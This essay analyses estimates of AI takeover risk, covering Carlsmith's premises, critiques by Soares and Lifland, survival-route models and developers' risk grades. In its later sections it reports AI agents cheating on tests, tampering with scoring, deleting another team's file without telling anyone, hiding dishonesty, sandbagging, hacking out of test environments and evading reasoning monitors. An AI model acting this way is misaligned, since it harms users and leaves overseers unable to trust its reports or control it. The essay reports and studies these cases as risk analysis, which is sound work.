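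Many people inside the leading AI companies want a way to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating don't yet exist. As The Decoder notes, it doesn't call for a pause.

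In September, Pachocki called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He also wanted companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

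Condon reports that President Trump agreed that month with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. That remark matters more than the agreement for companies that say they can't slow down without government help.

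OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closest to rejecting the racing assumption outright. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each new limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

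Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that a week earlier Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A perplexity limit would restrict how capable a model is, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model was playing the training game, so companies would still need another way to show that their safeguards worked.

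If every leading developer accepted such limits and an outside body enforced them, Cotra's racing assumption would be false. So far this is a proposal, and the same statement calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic's change in February is stronger evidence of how companies behave under competition because it altered a policy that was in force. OpenAI's pauses are also stronger evidence than its proposal because they were actions the company took.

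The assumption of a naive safety effort fits 2026 less well. Leading executives now talk publicly about losing control of AI, and at least one company has stopped training because of its agents' behaviour. Cotra warned that the assumption could still become true in effect if the least cautious developers pulled ahead, and Anthropic's reasoning in February shows that it takes this possibility seriously. For now, the leading companies seem to be competing hard while making some effort to prevent loss of control. Cotra's estimate of "more likely than not" doesn't cover that combination, so an estimator who thinks it will last needs a separate figure.

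## Estimates built from the ways catastrophe could be avoided

Cotra assumed that developers would do little to prevent a takeover and asked what would follow. Others list what would have to happen for humanity to avoid catastrophe, estimate the probability of that, and subtract it from one. The result depends heavily on how the items on the list combine.

Suppose a hiker lost on a mountain will survive if she reaches a hut or a rescue team finds her. She has a 50% chance of reaching the hut, and if she doesn't, the team has a 50% chance of finding her, so her chance of dying is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But to reach the hut, she may need good weather, a correct map and a working torch. If each has an independent 80% chance, she gets there only 51% of the time. Her chance of survival rises with each extra way she could be saved and falls with each extra condition that one of those ways requires.

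### Lifland's lasting safe state

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland complained that its premises lead readers to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should often think about how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared such a state to a "win condition" in strategy board games, such as a set of cards that puts a player in a very strong position to score later. His ultimate goal was a world where aligned APS systems have cut the chance of anyone creating a catastrophic misaligned one to almost nothing. An intermediate goal might be for the major developers to slow down together, use weaker AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research.

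Lifland accepted that the two approaches should agree in principle, but thought they give different answers in practice because people find it hard to account for the number of developers. Someone working through Carlsmith's premises tends to picture a particular system, or set of systems, and consider whether it will disempower humanity, while someone picturing a safe state has to consider whether the world will ever reach a point where nobody deploys such a system, including developers that don't exist yet. If that point is hard to reach, a very high probability for a premise like High-Impact Failures could be correct even though it feels overconfident. This is part of why Lifland's figures are higher than Carlsmith's. However, he got his 30% by multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, so it isn't a separate estimate of the chance of reaching safety.

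Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future is too broad a subject, because estimating it would mean considering people misusing aligned AI, mediocre futures without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal, and that it's worth working out which states are that stable.

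Carlsmith's 2070 deadline also limits how much the objection can raise his estimate. If every developer holds back until 2070 and one causes a catastrophe in 2075, humanity never reached a lasting safe state, but Carlsmith's six premises would not all have come true by 2070. Lifland's approach makes the most difference to someone who cares about the whole future.

Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, has since helped work out one such route in detail. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), governments would prohibit rapid cycles of AI improving AI, and companies would have to publish their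 research methods. If the deal broke down, the data centres built under it would be destroyed so nobody could use them to race faster than before.

The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Multiplying the 5–20% range by the remaining 85% gives about a 4–17% chance that humanity survives by this route. Humanity might also survive in other ways, so subtracting these figures from 100% would not give the risk of catastrophe.

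One commenter on the plan thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case restricting giant data centres would no longer be enough. Another replied that the plan also includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. If the first commenter is right, the safe state depends on the restraint of far more people than those in the two governments and a few companies.

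### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought that Carlsmith's reversed version of his argument was no check at all on the problem that worried him. In that version, humanity survives if any one of the premises fails, so the arithmetic favours survival exactly as much as before. Soares wanted to see a list of things that all have to go right, and offered an example. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it would need:

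- at least 20 years to prepare
- a fairly easy technical problem
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his own numbers, and the result is close to his estimate of over 77% only by coincidence. He reached that estimate by assigning 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version. Most of his hope in that estimate came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect".

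Soares thinks people will fail at alignment if it takes longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily difficult. That gap lasts only as long as everyone with such a system holds back, and he expects them to do this badly. In one of his examples, a foreign state has a copy of a team's unsafe system and is already using it recklessly, so the team decides that its own deployment would be less risky. In another, the employees who can see that a system is misaligned have too little influence to stop their colleagues from deploying it.

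Carlsmith found the foreign state example "pretty imaginable". But he expected developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and to get growing help from AI tools. In that case, safety wouldn't depend on finishing all the work in a short pause at the end. He guessed that he was somewhat more optimistic than Soares on many separate questions, and that these differences added up.

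He objected more directly that humanity might not need all three items on the list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose that survival is certain if all three conditions hold, and that humanity still has a 30% chance if any of them fails. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about double the original answer. The 30% is invented, but subtracting Soares's product from one to get the chance of catastrophe assumes that this figure is zero.

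*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a much longer list of conditions for avoiding ruin, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%. Several of the conditions concern deployment. Either one organisation must be years ahead of the rest, or every organisation able to build AGI must be cautious and avoid putting pressure on the others. Managers must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one when short of time. Nobody must leak the technology, and the team must not split up in a way that spreads it.

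Soares acknowledges that some of these items can replace others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary. He also accepts that the items are correlated, because a world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and is at least the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, though he doesn't think that chance is large.

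A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares never states a key premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger defended the premise by arguing that people are poor at science and mathematics compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of self-play. Go has fixed rules and a visible board, so AlphaGo Zero's success is only weak evidence that an AI could overpower people who were trying to stop it.

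### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but look for routes that would each be enough on their own. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
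- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Cultural plateau is the closest to a decision not to deploy, but it takes effect earlier, because under a ban nobody has a dangerous system to release. A technical plateau has the same result without anyone choosing it. In the alignment story, people may deploy extremely powerful systems as widely as they like. Under oversight, a laboratory might find a dangerous goal during testing and scrap the system instead of deploying it, or operators might shut the system down after its release. An estimate for oversight therefore combines restraint before deployment with control afterwards, much as Carlsmith's High-Impact Failures premise does.

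Cappelen and colleagues see serious problems with every way of avoiding catastrophe. A ban requires governments to agree that AI is dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. They think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring about a ban. Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while an accident big enough to cause one is much less likely. They note that public reactions to the Hindenburg disaster and several nuclear accidents held back airships and nuclear power, but that governments haven't systematically banned the devices that cause air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year.

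Oversight depends on people and equipment, which sometimes fail, and small risks add up over a long period. Whenever developers have a safe system, they are also tempted to build a more powerful one.

To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the probabilities that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this with tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity is safe as soon as one lands heads. Their examples use the following chances of success:

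| Example | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only by a factor of nine on each route. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of working, which puts the risk between about 32% and 81%. They print 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

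These estimates are illustrations, and nobody has measured their inputs. Cappelen and colleagues still argue that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance if the plateaus fail, to keep the risk at or below 5%. The estimates cover a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. AI systems could hold political power without any of these happening. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers the period to 2070 and includes permanent disempowerment.

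Success on one route to avoiding catastrophe can also make success on another less likely. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should put more effort into using accidents and near-accidents to win bans. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied in the same journal that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means.

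### One year of restraint and thirty

The event "nobody deploys a misaligned system" could go on either kind of list. Suppose one developer has such a system and a 1% chance of deploying it in any given year. Over a single year, restraint looks like a strong layer of protection, with a 99% chance of holding. But if ten developers have such systems for thirty years, restraint has to hold 300 times. The table shows the chance that nobody deploys one, assuming all developers and years are independent.

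| | One year | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 99% | 74% |
| Ten developers | 90% | 5% |

For ten developers to have a 90% chance of all holding back for thirty years, each would need a yearly chance of deployment of only about 0.035%. Freitas Groff (2023) points out in *AI Reference Classes* that many risks should be thought of as yearly, and the table shows how misleading it can be to enter a yearly figure where a thirty-year figure belongs.

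The 5% is probably too low, because the 300 chances wouldn't be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careful, and each developer has a 0.01% chance per year of deploying a misaligned system, and a 50% chance that it is careless, and each has a 1.99% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that nobody deploys a misaligned system for thirty years rises to about 49%. Nearly all of that comes from the careful world. Soares accepts this kind of correlation in his own list.

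Restraint might not have to last thirty years either. If researchers learned to align these systems after ten years, the chance of restraint lasting that long would be 37% even with full independence. A single deployment also might not cause a catastrophe, since Carlsmith expects people to withdraw some systems when they see problems. The chance that somebody eventually deploys a misaligned system is therefore higher, perhaps much higher, than the chance of catastrophe.

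Vredenburgh describes a similar difficulty for policymakers who want to avoid any serious chance of a terrible harm. Deploying each slightly more advanced system may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so they approve it. If they considered all the deployments together, they might forbid them. She doubts they will take this longer view, given how people have responded to climate change.

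She also questions whether a plateau would end the danger. If organisations have already spread AI through finance, politics and the armed forces, these systems could become fragile together, as banks did before the financial crisis, even if nobody builds a more powerful AI. In that case, banning new research wouldn't be enough, and people would also have to monitor the AI they had already deployed.

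### Why neither structure is neutral

An estimator who is unsure about everything might give every item 50%. The risk is then about 1.6% if the list has six steps that must all happen for catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's report, and about 98.4% if it has six requirements that must all be met for survival. The estimator is equally unsure in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the choice of list. Soares criticizes Carlsmith's method for producing the first kind of result, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy, but his own list can produce the second.

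Cappelen and colleagues start from the ways humanity could survive, hoping to shift the burden of proof onto people who think humanity will be fine. But their formula still requires four routes to survival to fail in a row before humanity is destroyed. They mention that someone could add a fifth route for survival stories they haven't thought of. Giving that route a 50% chance of working would halve every risk in their table.

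Uncertainty about the inputs has a similar effect. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when an estimate multiplies several conditional probabilities, one low value is enough to make the final risk low. Low-risk worlds are therefore more likely than people intuitively expect. The same reasoning applied to a list of requirements for survival would imply that high-risk worlds are more likely, because one unlikely requirement is enough to make survival improbable.

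Carlsmith replies that some claims really do require many things to happen, and others don't. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, multiplying several small probabilities is right. He thinks the skill lies in working out how many separate steps an argument has. Soares suggests making both lists and reconciling them. Accepting both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's example leaves 72.5% unassigned. Some of that belongs to futures where humanity survives even though a supposed requirement for survival isn't met, and some to catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false. The estimator has to decide how much belongs to each before using either figure as an overall estimate.

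## What developers' risk assessments say about systems already released

Most of the estimates so far concern systems that did not yet exist. Companies have now released many AI agents that sometimes cheat at tasks or ignore instructions, and outside testers have measured how often some of them do it. If any such behaviour makes a system misaligned, companies have already deployed misaligned systems, and the probability of deployment is 100%.

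Carlsmith's reading is much stricter because it requires an APS system that seeks power, and his fourth premise also requires over $1 trillion of damage. An agent that fakes a test result to finish a coding job is misbehaving, but it isn't seeking power and causes far less damage.

A few incidents from 2026 fall between the two readings. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. These agents arguably come close to being practically PS-misaligned, like the AI in Carlsmith's electrical grid example. But nobody had decided to give them access to those companies, so the incidents are more like his "unintentional deployment" than a release. The damage was also far less than a trillion dollars.

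### How developers grade the risk

In a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) assessed what it called sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It has since published similar assessments of newer models:

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
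| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Its models more broadly | Low |

None of these grades is a probability. In the pilot, Anthropic said it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise figure. That is reasonable, but it leaves estimators without a number for calculating the combined risk of several models. Assuming independent risks, twenty models rated "very low" carry a combined risk of about 2% if the rating means a 0.1% chance per model, and about 18% if it means 1%.

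The grades also describe a different event from Carlsmith's fourth premise. Anthropic is mostly concerned with actions that make a later disaster more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or planting bad data in a future model's training. A model could do this without causing much direct damage. The pilot left out test-hardcoding, in which a model writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem, so Anthropic doesn't treat ordinary cheating as the dangerous kind of misalignment.

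Companies also judge models against capability thresholds. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below a threshold for the ability to do AI research, so its policy did not depend on the pilot's conclusion. OpenAI's and Google's 2025 safety frameworks also set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model below such a level may be safe to release because it can't do much harm, but a developer can find that a model is below the level without estimating the chance that it is misaligned.

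### What the grades rest on

Anthropic based its pilot risk assessment on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also relied on its monitoring, and warned that a large change in the model's abilities, its alignment or the safeguards could raise the risk substantially.

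Two of the three claims are about things the model couldn't do, so much of the reassurance was bound to weaken as models improved. By the following April, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) split its risk estimate into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also riskier than any earlier one because it was more capable.

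These two judgements are consistent. In an invented example, the chance that the model makes an attempt falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 2% to 10%. The overall risk then rises from 0.02% to 0.05%.

To judge whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful, Anthropic looked for training tasks that might reward power-seeking, monitored the training, and examined artificial tests and records of the model's real work inside the company. The model sometimes ignored instructions to get round a technical obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses (fewer than 2,000 in a billion), it also was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind this behaviour and had "moderate confidence" that the model wouldn't attempt any kind of sabotage it considered.

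The April assessment covers only use within Anthropic, because few outside customers had access. Carlsmith counts internal use as deployment, so the assessment is evidence about deployment in his sense, but it isn't enough to determine whether a general release would be safe.

The testing organisation METR has reviewed some of this work with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but thought the company might be overconfident about the model's tendencies. A model might act on a simple misaligned goal without writing down its reasoning, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss the goal. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and the experience with earlier models.

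METR (2026) also agreed with the grade for Opus 4.6, but was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results. It noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

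According to a critique published by Redwood Research, the current tests of Mythos Preview aren't critical, because models at its capability level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests find. If so, the "very low" risk grade mostly reflects a prior belief about what such models can do. An estimator who already shares that belief shouldn't lower their estimate again because of the grade.

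In August, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Anthropic also disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which it uses heavily but doesn't plan to release. Anthropic may be showing restraint, or the model might be specialised for internal work, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Carlsmith's definition, Anthropic has plausibly deployed Model 2 even without releasing it.

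### Why a cheating rate is not a probability of misalignment

Measured rates of misbehaviour look more precise than verbal grades. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the high end, with 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

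Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The scores of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash are average rates of cheating across 25 test scenarios, not the chances that the models are misaligned. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Carlsmith counts a model as misaligned if even one input it receives in use leads it to seek power. A model that seized power in one rare situation outside the tests would meet that definition but could still score 0%.

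A model could also cheat constantly without seeking power. The agent that deleted the file, for example, gained no influence over anyone. Some cheating may not be deliberate. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about what they had done, the models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Misunderstanding the rules is a product fault, but it's much less worrying than planning to deceive.

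How often agents cheat also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests its agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

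Models may also change their behaviour because they are trying to guess a test's purpose. Forkast describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tried to guess the purpose of the test and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. METR detected more cheating in the same model than in any public model it had evaluated before. Either result would be hard to correct for the model's guesses, since a wrong guess could make its behaviour look better or worse.

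These rates also don't measure harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI classifier sorted. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe (critical or irreversible) harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents cause harm, because most people don't post when an agent works properly.

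Gray Swan's figures are still useful for comparing developers. Anthropic believes its April grade would also describe the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The range in Gray Swan's figures, from 0.8% to 62.8%, suggests that they don't, so a reassuring assessment of one company's model shouldn't determine the risk estimate for other companies' models.

### What should happen to the third premise

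For Alignment Difficulty, the clearest lesson from current products is that a system with obvious faults can still be attractive to deploy. Companies have released agents that cheat in more than half of test runs. This supports Soares's view that people would use a system even if it didn't look very good, at least when the faults seem tolerable.

The evidence on how hard it is to build aligned systems is mixed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. That makes cheating more worrying than its direct harm would suggest. But when Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to its normal training didn't readily lead to subtle or coherent misalignment, though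 it ran those experiments on models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

The low scores at the top of Gray Swan's ranking are some evidence that developers can train visible misbehaviour out of a capable model. The size of the update depends on how likely such scores would be if alignment were hard. Consider someone who starts with Carlsmith's 40% for this premise, and thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing scores this low if the premise is false and a 60% chance if it is true. Their estimate should fall to about 31%:

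(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

But if they think training can hide a problem almost as easily as it removes one, they might replace the 60% with 85%, and the estimate would fall only to about 39%. These inputs are invented, but I think the smaller update is closer to right, because the tests measure visible cheating, while the premise is about power-seeking in situations testers may not have tried.

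### What should happen to the fourth premise

A release without incident is often almost no evidence against High-Impact Failures, the fourth premise, because that premise assumes that the third is true. If the models in use today happen to be well aligned, their good behaviour doesn't show what would happen if people deployed misaligned ones.

Capability matters just as much. A model that couldn't cause a trillion dollars of damage if it tried would have been released without major incident whether or not it was aligned. Someone who gives the premise a 65% probability should therefore still give it 65% after ten such releases.

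The answer changes once a model is capable enough to cause a disaster. Suppose such a model had a 50% chance of causing one by now if the premise is true. The absence of a disaster should then lower the estimate from 65% to about 48%. If there is only a 20% chance that the model is capable enough, the estimate should fall only to about 63%. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might also avoid acting for months after release because it couldn't risk getting caught. It thinks this is very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, since earlier failures would probably have given some warning. A few months without a disaster would be less reassuring for stronger models.

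Incidents can be more informative than releases without them. The cyberattacks during testing are a reason to raise the estimate, because they show that developers can fail to contain systems they are watching, but also a reason to lower it, because the companies noticed and responded while the damage was still limited. Neither the failure nor the response is direct evidence of whether people would knowingly deploy a system that sought power. Customers who put up with an agent that deletes the wrong file might still refuse one that had made hidden copies of itself.

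## Whether the deployment step is counted twice

Several of Carlsmith's premises depend on how careful developers are. Someone who lowers their probability for Alignment Difficulty because companies test their systems well, then gives the same testing full credit again in High-Impact Failures, counts it twice, and their final estimate will be too low. Someone who raises both probabilities because companies are racing can also count the same factor twice and end up with an estimate that is too high.

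### Where caution enters the argument

Deployment comes into three consecutive premises of Carlsmith's argument, as a motive in Incentives, a temptation in Alignment Difficulty and an actual event in High-Impact Failures. Caution could make any of these premises false, and Disempowerment as well:

| Premise | How caution could make it false | Role in Carlsmith's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | People choose other kinds of AI because they are safer | Very small |
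| Alignment Difficulty | Testing exposes bad systems, and liability and fear make doubtful ones unattractive | Moderate |
| High-Impact Failures | People respond to warning shots by holding systems back or controlling them better | Large |
| Disempowerment | People contain the damage after a very costly failure | Large |

The overlap with the Incentives premise matters least. Carlsmith lists the danger of agentic systems as one reason the economy might come to rely on other kinds of AI, but that danger isn't the main reason he gives the premise a 20% chance of being false.

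Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures have much more in common. Carlsmith includes regulation and personal danger among his reasons for doubting both. He also mentions limits on a system's abilities and on the time horizon of its objectives. Such limits could count against Alignment Difficulty by making it easier to build a system that never seeks power in practice, and against High-Impact Failures by reducing the damage from a system that does.

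If Alignment Difficulty, the third premise, is true, these limits have presumably not made aligned systems easy to build, so they deserve less weight in the fourth premise. A system that behaves well in order to be released needs objectives that extend beyond its release. To the extent that the third premise is true because of such deception, short-term objectives are a weaker reason to doubt the fourth.

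The Disempowerment step assumes that misaligned systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage, so earlier efforts to correct them weren't enough. This is a reason for pessimism about later efforts, but a failure on that scale could also provoke a much stronger response than anything before it. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans on some automated systems. He points out that people have limited their use of nuclear power and avoided human cloning. Even so, he writes that by this stage "things are looking dire".

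### When a shared cause is harmless

One cause can affect two premises without being counted twice, as long as the probability given to the second premise reflects what the first, if true, implies about that cause.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that developers are cautious. Alignment Difficulty has a 20% chance of being true if they are cautious and a 60% chance if they are careless, so its overall probability is 40%. If Alignment Difficulty is true, High-Impact Failures has a 30% chance of being true with cautious developers and an 80% chance with careless ones.

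Alignment Difficulty is three times as likely with careless developers, so learning that it is true makes caution less likely:

P(cautious given Alignment Difficulty) = (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.25

The probability of High-Impact Failures should use this new figure:

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.675

The chance that both premises are true is therefore 0.4 × 0.675 = 27%. An estimator who forgets to update and still gives caution a 50% chance gets 55% for High-Impact Failures and 22% for both premises.

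The possibility of caution lowers the probability of both premises in the correct calculation too. If developers were certain to be careless, the two probabilities would be 60% and 80%, and the chance of both would be 48%. The possibility of caution correctly reduces this to 27%. Reducing it further to 22% is a mistake, because that assumes developers are more cautious than they probably are in the futures where Alignment Difficulty is true.

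The error grows if the estimator repeats it for Disempowerment. Suppose Disempowerment has a 20% chance with cautious developers and a 50% chance with careless ones. The correct chance that all three premises are true is 12.6%. Someone who assumes a 50% chance of cautious developers at every step gets 7.7%, which is almost 40% too low.

Failing to update can also make an estimate too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that early systems frighten people by visibly seeking power. These scares are more common when alignment is hard, so Alignment Difficulty has a 60% chance of being true if there are scares and a 20% chance if there aren't, which makes 40% overall. Because people respond to the scares, High-Impact Failures has a 30% chance of being true if there are scares and an 80% chance if there aren't. Learning that Alignment Difficulty is true raises the chance of scares to 75%. High-Impact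 Failures should then get 42.5%, and the chance that both premises are true is 17%. An estimator who leaves the chance of scares at 50% gets 55% and 22% instead.

Carlsmith's framework contains both kinds of cause. If alignment is hard because developers are careless, the fourth premise becomes more likely. People may become more careful if the difficulty is obvious, but deceptive systems would weaken this effect because there would be fewer warning signs.

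### The multiple-stage fallacy

Failing to update is part of a more general complaint about risk decompositions, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination.

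By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that this required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. An estimator who refuses to use probabilities that high because they look overconfident can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

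Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three main objections to the way people use the method:

- They multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages. Even people who know the rule tend to update too little when they only imagine a surprising event, compared with how much they would update if they saw it happen.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
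- They prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list leads to a lower product. A motivated sceptic is also tempted to make the list longer.

Kaufman was responding to Yudkowsky, who had called one of Kaufman's estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing his body after death in the hope that someone could later revive him) would work for him. He pointed out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed.

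He had also tried to imagine the later stages. People who could scan a frozen brain and simulate it on a computer would probably have very cheap and powerful computers, so he didn't think the cost of the simulation was likely to be the obstacle. He agreed that such a world is hard to imagine fully, and considered this a good reason to take the results less seriously.

He also rejected the charge of motivated scepticism. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had decided how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up.

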